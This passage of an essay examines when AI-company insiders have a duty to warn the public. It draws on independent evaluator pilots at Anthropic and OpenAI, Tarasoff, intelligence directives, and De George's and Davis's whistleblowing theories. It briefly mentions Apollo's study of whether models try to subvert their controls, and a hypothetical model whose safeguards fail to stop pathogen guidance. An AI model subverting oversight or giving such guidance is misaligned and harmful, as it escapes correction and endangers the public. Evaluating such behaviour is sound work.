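METR's first results under the Anthropic arrangement came out on 5 November. *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI was speeding up the company's research. METR could share its broadest conclusions freely, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it was removing information "that could accelerate other AI developers". This closely matches Bostrom's argument about races, but it also suits a company with rivals. Readers know that the redactions exist but can't judge whether each one was necessary.

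The arrangement still revealed something that otherwise would have come out only through a leak. In August, Anthropic had reported publicly that AI had sped up its research considerably but had not yet doubled the pace. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) explains that a private version of the report was less certain. Its central estimate was just below a twofold speedup, which Anthropic thought was more likely too high than too low, but the company considered it plausible that the true figure was above two. METR calculated that one of the company's leading indicators implied a figure of 1.97. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's own early-warning threshold. METR could publish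 the difference between the two versions with the company's knowledge, whereas an employee who noticed it would have had to break a confidentiality agreement to tell anyone outside.

OpenAI's terms are much more restrictive. Altman had promised "employee-like access" in September. Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026) welcomed the pilots and the choice of assessors but argued that the pilots fell short of that promise. Mowshowitz thought Goodfire's role, which is mainly to help OpenAI's own researchers, looked a lot like contract work. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* says its access is not comparable to an employee's. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a project to find out whether models try to subvert the controls on them. According to EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI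 Safety Pilot* (2026), by 4 December Apollo's head of research was complaining that OpenAI had treated the job as covering "one part of one model's training". The limits might leave Apollo unable to reach a firm answer.

Two of OpenAI's restrictions on assessors matter particularly to frightened staff. Transluce can examine at least one internal-only model but can't publish what it finds there, and unreleased models are the ones that worry insiders most. Its full findings go to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, so somebody with authority will read them. According to the terms Mowshowitz quotes, Apollo can't publish anything based on conversations with employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. It's fair to protect the company from rumours, but this also means that an employee can't get a warning to the public just by confiding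 in an assessor.

She may still be able to tell the assessor where to look. If OpenAI lets her talk to Transluce's staff, she could suggest that they ask for a particular evaluation or set of logs. OpenAI may refuse the request, but Transluce has promised to publish its requests and which ones the company declined.

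## When does an insider have a duty to warn?

American law seldom requires anyone to warn a stranger of danger. Someone who sees a blind man walking towards the edge of a railway platform can usually stay silent legally. The best-known exception began with a murder in Berkeley, California. The conditions that judges and legislators have attached to that exception are a useful first test of what an AI insider owes the public.

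### The murder of Tatiana Tarasoff

In August 1969 Prosenjit Poddar, a patient at a University of California hospital, told his psychologist, Lawrence Moore, that he was going to kill a young woman when she returned from Brazil. He didn't name her, but Moore could easily have worked out that he meant Tatiana Tarasoff. Moore asked the campus police to help him commit Poddar to a mental hospital. Officers detained Poddar, but he seemed rational and promised to stay away from Tarasoff, so they let him go. According to the lawsuit Tarasoff's parents later brought, Moore's superior, Harvey Powelson, then told staff to destroy Moore's notes and take no further steps to confine Poddar. Nobody warned Tarasoff or her family. On 27 October Poddar went to her home and killed her.

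A trial court dismissed the lawsuit, but the Supreme Court of California revived it in *Tarasoff v. Regents of University of California* (1976). The majority held that a therapist must take reasonable care to protect the intended victim once he concludes, or by the standards of his profession should have concluded, that a patient poses a serious danger of violence to her. Depending on the case, he might have to warn her, tell the police or take other steps.

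The therapists had argued that patients won't speak openly unless they trust the therapist to keep their secrets. The judges agreed that confidentiality was important and said therapists shouldn't routinely report threats, since patients carry out very few of them. They also said a therapist who does disclose a threat should reveal no more than the danger requires. But they concluded that "the protective privilege ends where the public peril begins."

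The American Psychiatric Association and other professional bodies argued that therapists' predictions of violence were wrong more often than right. The majority replied that saving lives justified some unnecessary warnings. Justice Mosk agreed with the result only because these therapists had predicted the killing, and he objected to blaming a therapist for failing to predict one. Justice Clark, who dissented, feared that the duty would drive dangerous people away from treatment and so lead to more violence.

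Moore had reported the danger and his boss had overruled him, but the judges still let the failure-to-warn claim proceed against both men, so raising a danger internally did not necessarily fulfill a duty to warn. The police also knew about the threat, but that knowledge alone did not create a duty to Tarasoff, because they had no special relationship with her or with Poddar.

The same court limited the duty in *Thompson v. County of Alameda* (1980). The county had sent a violent young offender home even though he had said he would kill a child in the neighbourhood, and he killed a boy there within a day. The majority held that the county had no duty to warn local parents because the offender had not threatened an identifiable child. It also thought that officials would have to issue so many general warnings that the warnings would give little protection.

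California's legislature narrowed the duty again in 1985. Therapists there are now liable only if a patient has communicated a serious threat of physical violence against a reasonably identifiable victim. After a patient killed Keith Ewing, an appeals court ruled in 2004 that a warning from the patient's father could count as such a communication, according to Minnesota State's *Confidentiality and its limits*. Most American states impose some version of the duty. University of Minnesota's *Duty to Warn/ Duty to Protect* lists three usual requirements: a professional relationship, a communicated serious threat of violence, and a reasonably identifiable victim.

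### The spies' duty to warn

American intelligence agencies have a broader duty. James Clapper, then director of national intelligence, formalised it in Intelligence Community Directive 191 in July 2015. An agency that obtains "credible and specific information" about an impending threat to kill, seriously injure or kidnap someone must warn the intended victim or whoever protects them. The Federation of American Scientists' *Intelligence Agencies Have a “Duty to Warn” Endangered Persons* (2015) points out that the directive covers foreigners as well as Americans. It also covers threats to groups and buildings and, unlike the "no double standard" rule for embassies, applies whether or not officials have done anything to protect themselves.

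Techdirt's *James Clapper Says Intelligence Community Has 'Duty To Warn' Endangered People* (2015) reproduces the six exceptions. An agency need not warn someone if:

- the victim, or the victim's protector, already knows about the specific threat
- the victim is in danger only because of taking part in an armed conflict
- the agency reasonably believes that the victim is a terrorist, a drug trafficker or a violent criminal
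- the warning would unduly endanger American personnel, sources, methods or operations
- the information came from a foreign government, and the warning would unduly endanger that government's personnel, sources, methods or operations
- there is no reasonable way to warn the victim.

Techdirt suspected that the main purpose was to list the occasions when agencies could stay silent. The exception for sources and methods is broad, but an agency can often protect them by delivering the warning anonymously and leaving out how it knows. Agencies do sometimes warn even adversaries. In March 2024 the United States told Russia about a planned terrorist attack in Moscow, and the US embassy there publicly advised people to avoid concerts. Vladimir Putin dismissed such warnings as blackmail. Days later, gunmen killed more than 140 people at a Moscow concert hall.

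No statute required any of this in 2015. Congress has since built on the directive in Title 50, §3374 of the U.S. Code, out of concern about Iranian plots against former American officials.

### Two employees

Suppose an evaluator at an AI company finds that an unreleased model can reliably guide an untrained person through making a dangerous pathogen, and that the model's safeguards don't prevent this. The company plans to release the model next month and hasn't told anyone outside about the finding. An engineer who maintains the company's training software has seen no alarming results, but he has read the published research and thinks there is a 10% chance that AI will kill everyone within a decade.

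Neither of them has a legal duty under *Tarasoff*, which no American court appears to have extended to AI researchers. As a moral test, the requirement of a special relationship is easier for them to meet than it looks. The Supreme Court of California needed such a relationship only because the danger came from someone else's conduct, that of the therapists' patient, Poddar. People already owe reasonable care to anyone their own conduct foreseeably endangers, and an AI company makes its own models. The court also cited a federal ruling that protected the government's discretion over how and when to conduct a nuclear test, but not its failure to give people proper notice. By analogy, a company entitled to build a dangerous model may still have to warn people about it.

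The requirement of an identifiable victim is a bigger obstacle. The evaluator can't name the people a future terrorist might infect, and the engineer is worried about everyone on Earth. Directive 191 covers threats to groups, but only when someone intends the harm and it is impending. The evaluator knows what the model could help a murderer do, but she has no evidence that anyone in particular plans to use it that way. The engineer's forecast fails almost every part of the test. An employee reviewing flagged conversations who read a user's detailed plan to kill his former wife would easily meet it.

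Oddly, these rules weaken the duty to warn as the number of people in danger grows. Courts limited the therapist's duty this way for a practical reason, which is that people can do little with a warning given to their whole neighbourhood. But the evaluator can warn the few people able to delay the release, who are easy to identify. The courts' reason therefore doesn't excuse her silence, although it is a fairly good excuse for the engineer's.

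### De George: preventing harm

Richard De George, an American philosopher of business, developed the standard account of when employees should go public. He was writing about the Ford Pinto, a small car of the 1970s whose fuel tank could rupture when another car hit it from behind, and he thought that critics expected too much of Ford's engineers. In the passage that Lee, in *DeGeorge's Conditions*, quotes, employees may go public about an unsafe product if three conditions hold:

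1. The product will do serious and considerable harm.
2. They have told their superiors.
3. If their superiors did nothing satisfactory, they have tried every other channel in the company, including the board.

They have an obligation to go public only if two further conditions hold:

4. They have documented evidence that would convince a reasonable, impartial observer that they are right and the company is wrong.
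5. They have strong evidence that going public will in fact prevent the harm.

Meeting the third condition could take months, a serious problem if the release is next week. TU Delft's *When is whistle blowing morally required?* relaxes this condition by letting an employee skip internal steps that would be unreasonable given the risk to herself and others. It also relaxes the fifth condition, so that she needs only good reason to believe that speaking out will probably prevent the harm at reasonable cost.

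### Davis: taking part in a wrong

Michael Davis, another American philosopher, thought this account didn't fit what whistleblowers do. They often speak too late to prevent the harm, and they often suffer far more than anyone could demand of a bystander. Davis (1996), in *Some Paradoxes of Whistleblowing*, tested his alternative on Roger Boisjoly, an engineer at Morton Thiokol, which made the space shuttle's booster rockets. The night before *Challenger*'s launch in January 1986, Boisjoly and his colleagues argued that cold weather could make the rockets' rubber seals fail. Managers overruled them, and all seven astronauts died the next day. Boisjoly then told a presidential commission what had happened. According to Santa Clara University's *Occidental Engineering Case Study Part 7*, people at Thiokol treated him as a traitor, and the company eventually put him on permanent leave.

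Boisjoly's testimony couldn't save the astronauts, but Davis argued that a duty to speak out comes "from complicity in wrongdoing rather than from the ability to prevent harm" (quoted in *Whistleblowing*, Oxford University Press). On his theory, an employee must reveal what she has learned through her work if she belongs to the organisation voluntarily, it is committing a serious moral wrong, and her work will contribute to that wrong unless she speaks. She must also have good grounds for believing these things. If Boisjoly had kept quiet, he would have helped Thiokol hide what it had known.

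Defenders of the older account reply that Davis misread his examples. They argue, for instance, that Boisjoly's testimony came too late to prevent the *Challenger* disaster but could help prevent the next one. That is a fair reply about *Challenger*, but the two theories still lead to different conclusions in other cases.

### Where the theories disagree

| Condition | Evaluator with the pathogen result | Engineer with the 10% estimate |
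|---|---|---|
| De George: serious harm | Yes | Yes, if he is right |
| De George: has told superiors and tried other internal channels | Yes, once the board has refused to act | Yes, if he has done the same |
| De George: evidence that would convince an impartial observer | Yes, in the test records | No, because informed people disagree |
| De George: strong evidence that publicity will prevent the harm | Possibly, since the company could delay the release | No |
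| Davis: contributes to a serious wrong by the company | Yes, if it releases the model and relies on her testing | Only if building such models at this level of risk is wrong |

On De George's account, the evaluator may go public once the board has turned her down, and must do so if publicity is likely to stop the release. On Davis's account, she must speak if the company releases the model anyway and uses her work to do it. In either case, she should describe the danger without revealing details that would help someone cause it. The two accounts disagree about her only if no official can stop the release and the public is unlikely to. De George would then let her stay silent, but Davis wouldn't, because she would still be helping the company do wrong.

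An accountant might come across the same test records in a misdirected email. He has proof and may be able to prevent the harm, so De George's conditions could require him to speak. On Davis's theory he probably has no duty, since his work doesn't contribute to the release. De George's answer seems better here, because working only on payroll seems a poor reason to let many people die when he could prevent it.

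Under De George's conditions, the engineer may warn the public but is not obliged to. He hardly needs permission, because an opinion based on published research reveals no secrets. On Davis's theory, the answer depends on how he judges his employer. If he thinks having a careful company in the race makes catastrophe less likely, he has no wrongdoing to reveal. But if he thinks it is seriously wrong to impose a 10% risk of death on people who never agreed to it, his daily work contributes to that wrong.

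But speaking wouldn't end his contribution, because he would be back at work on the training software the next morning. Davis's theory works best for wrongs that depend on secrecy, such as a cover-up. When a company has already told investors that its technology might cause a catastrophe, a worried engineer can stop taking part only by leaving or changing jobs. After three years at OpenAI, Saunders similarly suggested in *Principles for the AGI Race* that the safest default for people who can't uphold their principles inside an AI company is to leave.

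Insiders can also leave silently. The physicist Joseph Rotblat left the American atomic bomb project in late 1944, when it became clear that Germany would not build a bomb. He agreed not to discuss his reasons with colleagues and let them think he was worried about his wife in Poland. He had stopped contributing, but nobody learned anything from his departure. Saunders also planned to leave OpenAI quietly, to avoid making trouble for those who stayed, but changed his mind when he saw the non-disparagement agreement.

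The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Business Ethics* notes that Davis's account applies only to people who still belong to the organisation, so Edward Snowden, who revealed secret American surveillance programmes, wouldn't count as a whistleblower. Many philosophers find that hard to accept. It is even harder to accept in AI, because an engineer's code may be used to train new models long after he has left.

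### What professional codes require

Engineers have written versions of this duty into their codes of ethics. According to *Responsibility and Creativity in Engineering* (National Academies Press), the most valuable of these codes come from problems engineers have met in practice.

The US National Society of Professional Engineers (NSPE) tells its members in its code of ethics to put the public's safety, health and welfare first. If someone overrules an engineer's judgement in circumstances that endanger life or property, she must notify her employer or client and any other appropriate authority. She must keep her employer's information confidential unless the law or the code authorises or requires her to disclose it.

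The code of the IEEE, the main international society for electrical and electronic engineers, commits members "to disclose promptly factors that might endanger the public or the environment." It doesn't specify whom they should tell. Read literally, it would cover the engineer's 10% estimate, but also nearly any concern an engineer has about a machine's safety.

The Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), the largest society of computing professionals, has the most relevant code of ethics. Members must report signs of risks that might result in harm, and "it may be necessary to 'blow the whistle'" if their leaders don't act. They must first assess the situation carefully, because misguided reports can themselves do harm. The code calls for extraordinary care over the risks of machine learning. Members may disclose confidential information that is evidence of a breach of the law or the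 code, but only to appropriate authorities. Under this code, the evaluator could more easily justify taking her test records to a state official than to a newspaper.

These codes bind AI researchers only weakly, because they apply only to members and a society can do little more than expel someone who breaks them. State boards can take away an engineer's licence, but few AI researchers have one, and the body that sets the American licensing exams dropped its software engineering exam in 2019 because so few people took it. AI research also has nothing like the settled professional standards that the Californian judges applied to therapists. A researcher who doesn't belong to the ACM hasn't made its members' promise to report serious risks, but she would find it hard to argue that she owes strangers less protection than a member does.

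### Silence, half-truths and lies

An engineer who thinks his company's whole project should stop misleads hardly anyone by keeping that opinion to himself, but he does mislead his audience if he gives a talk about how seriously the company takes safety and leaves it out.

In 2023 Connor Leahy and Gabriel Alfour, who ran the AI company Conjecture, argued that much of the AI safety community was lying in this way. They had met many people who thought progress towards AGI should stop but considered this politically impossible. These people were careful not to say anything false, but they publicly supported milder policies and kept quiet about their real view so that politicians would keep taking them seriously. Leahy and Alfour said that hiding one's beliefs "in ways that predictably leads people to believe false things" is lying, whatever the motive. When the aim was to win influence, they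 called it lying for personal gain.

Leahy and Alfour's main example was the responsible scaling policy, under which a company keeps building more powerful models as long as it adds suitable safeguards. Some researchers praised these policies loudly without mentioning that they would rather everyone stopped. As a result, Leahy and Alfour said, people often told them that they were in a minority and that most of the safety community saw an acceptable way to continue. When people hid their beliefs, they made it harder for others to state theirs.

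A commenter on the post objected to the word "lying". People normally use it for saying something they believe is false, and it isn't obvious that leaving something out is as bad. He also said it isn't dishonest to support a second-best policy. Someone who wants a minimum wage of $20 an hour can campaign for $15 because it has a better chance of passing, provided she isn't dishonest about her preference elsewhere.

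The commenter is right about both the word and the minimum wage. But he concedes much of what Leahy and Alfour wanted when he adds his proviso, because they were complaining about people who let listeners form a false impression of their preferences.

A stronger defence is that professionals ordinarily say only part of what they think. Barristers don't tell juries what they think of their clients, and civil servants defend policies they argued against. They mislead hardly anyone, because everybody knows their role. A company's press officer can rely on the same understanding, but a safety researcher usually can't, because audiences invite her as an expert and assume she is giving her own overall view.

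She can easily avoid the problem by adding a sentence such as "I would rather the whole industry stopped, but it isn't going to, so I support this law." If she thinks saying this would lose her too much influence inside the company, she can decline the invitation. But if she accepts and answers "Are you optimistic?" with a cheerful account of recent research, she can't fairly call herself honest just because every sentence was true.

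### Reasons for staying silent

The most common excuse for staying silent is that a belief isn't knowledge. *Tarasoff* weakens that excuse, because the court imposed a duty on therapists, whose predictions of violence were more often wrong than right. If one in three of a therapist's predictions comes true, he will needlessly frighten two people for every one he gives a chance to escape, which seems reasonable. But a therapist has examined the patient and has professional standards to guide him. The engineer has neither, so he should present his estimate as an opinion and give his reasons. Uncertainty is still a poor reason for the evaluator to withhold a result she can reproduce.

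Another excuse for staying silent is that the public already knows. Directive 191 contains a similar exception, but it applies only when the victim is aware of the specific threat. The excuse is fairly good for the engineer, because most people have now heard that AI might be catastrophic and he would mainly be adding his name to a long list. It does not excuse the insider who knows about the pathogen result, because nobody outside the company has heard about it.

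Legislators can act on a warning, although some insiders doubt that listeners could do anything with one, and *Thompson* supports the view that general alarms protect few people. People may also want to know about a danger even when they can't avoid it. In 1961 the psychiatrist Donald Oken found that 90% of doctors at a Chicago hospital preferred not to tell patients they had cancer. By 1979, 97% of doctors in a similar survey in Rochester, New York, preferred to tell them. Patients who knew could settle their affairs and choose how to spend their time, even when no treatment would save them. A cancer diagnosis, however, is usually much more certain than a forecast about AI.

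A more serious objection is that speaking out can harm the insider. Boot (2022), in *Whistleblowing, ethics of*, asks whether the risk of bullying, dismissal or prison makes whistleblowing supererogatory, meaning good but beyond what duty requires. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of Tyler Shultz, who exposed the blood-testing company Theranos and whose family then paid hundreds of thousands of dollars in legal costs. On De George's account, such risks can remove the duty, since people needn't make enormous sacrifices to help others. They matter less on Davis's theory, because someone who takes part in wrongdoing, such as a getaway driver, isn't excused by badly needing the money.

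For AI staff, the duty to warn depends heavily on what they would be giving up. A researcher with $20 million in vested shares can afford to lose her job, but a colleague on a work visa may have only 60 days to find a new employer or leave the country. People also risk much less by stating an opinion than by disclosing a secret, so although the engineer's duty is weak, he would often lose little by fulfilling it. The evaluator can reduce her risk by seeing a lawyer and reporting to an official before she considers going to a journalist.

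The Minnesota State textbook takes a stricter view of who has to make such sacrifices. It holds that professionals whose work contributes to public harm must speak, while for everyone else whistleblowing is admirable but optional. One of its examples is Ronald Haeberle, an army photographer who recorded the massacre of more than 500 Vietnamese civilians at My Lai in March 1968. He left the army within two weeks but published his pictures only in November 1969, after newspapers had broken the story. The textbook considers the argument that he had no duty to come forward because he wasn't a professional. It also gives the more convincing argument that he had a duty whatever his profession, because he had the most powerful evidence and had reason to think that similar killings were continuing.

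### Rank, contribution and false reassurance

Senior people usually know more and have more power to change the outcome, so they are more responsible if they do nothing. Their power also changes what they should do first. A chief scientist who can stop a dangerous release should stop it, not just warn the public. A junior evaluator can only report what she has found. If her manager dismisses the report, he takes on most of the responsibility, as Powelson did when he countermanded Moore, but *Tarasoff* suggests that she may still have some.

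People who add to a risk have a greater duty to warn than people who merely know about it. An engineer who trains the models is helping to create the danger, while a receptionist who overhears him discussing it contributes almost nothing. Safety researchers are harder to place because their work may make a model less dangerous but may also give the company the confidence to release it. If the company cites a researcher's safeguards as the reason a release is safe, and she believes they are inadequate, her work is adding to the risk.

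Saunders's principles put a heavier burden on whoever is taking the risk. He thinks nobody should impose a significant risk on others without overwhelming, independently reviewed evidence of a net benefit. He suggests that the benefits might need to be ten times the costs, to allow for errors in the calculation. By that standard, the company has to show that catastrophe is unlikely, and a frightened engineer doesn't have to prove otherwise. Staff who know that nobody has shown this have something to report, even if they can't estimate the danger.

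The duty is strongest when an insider knows that her company is falsely reassuring the public. Suppose she evaluates a model and finds a serious biological risk, but the company announces that its evaluations found none. People who knew nothing about the risk are now misinformed about it, partly because of her work. She has the records, so she can easily meet De George's demand for evidence. She also meets Davis's condition, because her silence now supports a deception. If the company won't correct the statement, she should at least refuse to put her name to it and tell an official who can demand the results.

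The engineer could face a smaller version of the same choice. His chief executive might say publicly that nobody at the company believes AI could kill everyone. The engineer would know this is false, because he believes it could, and he could correct the claim without revealing any test results.
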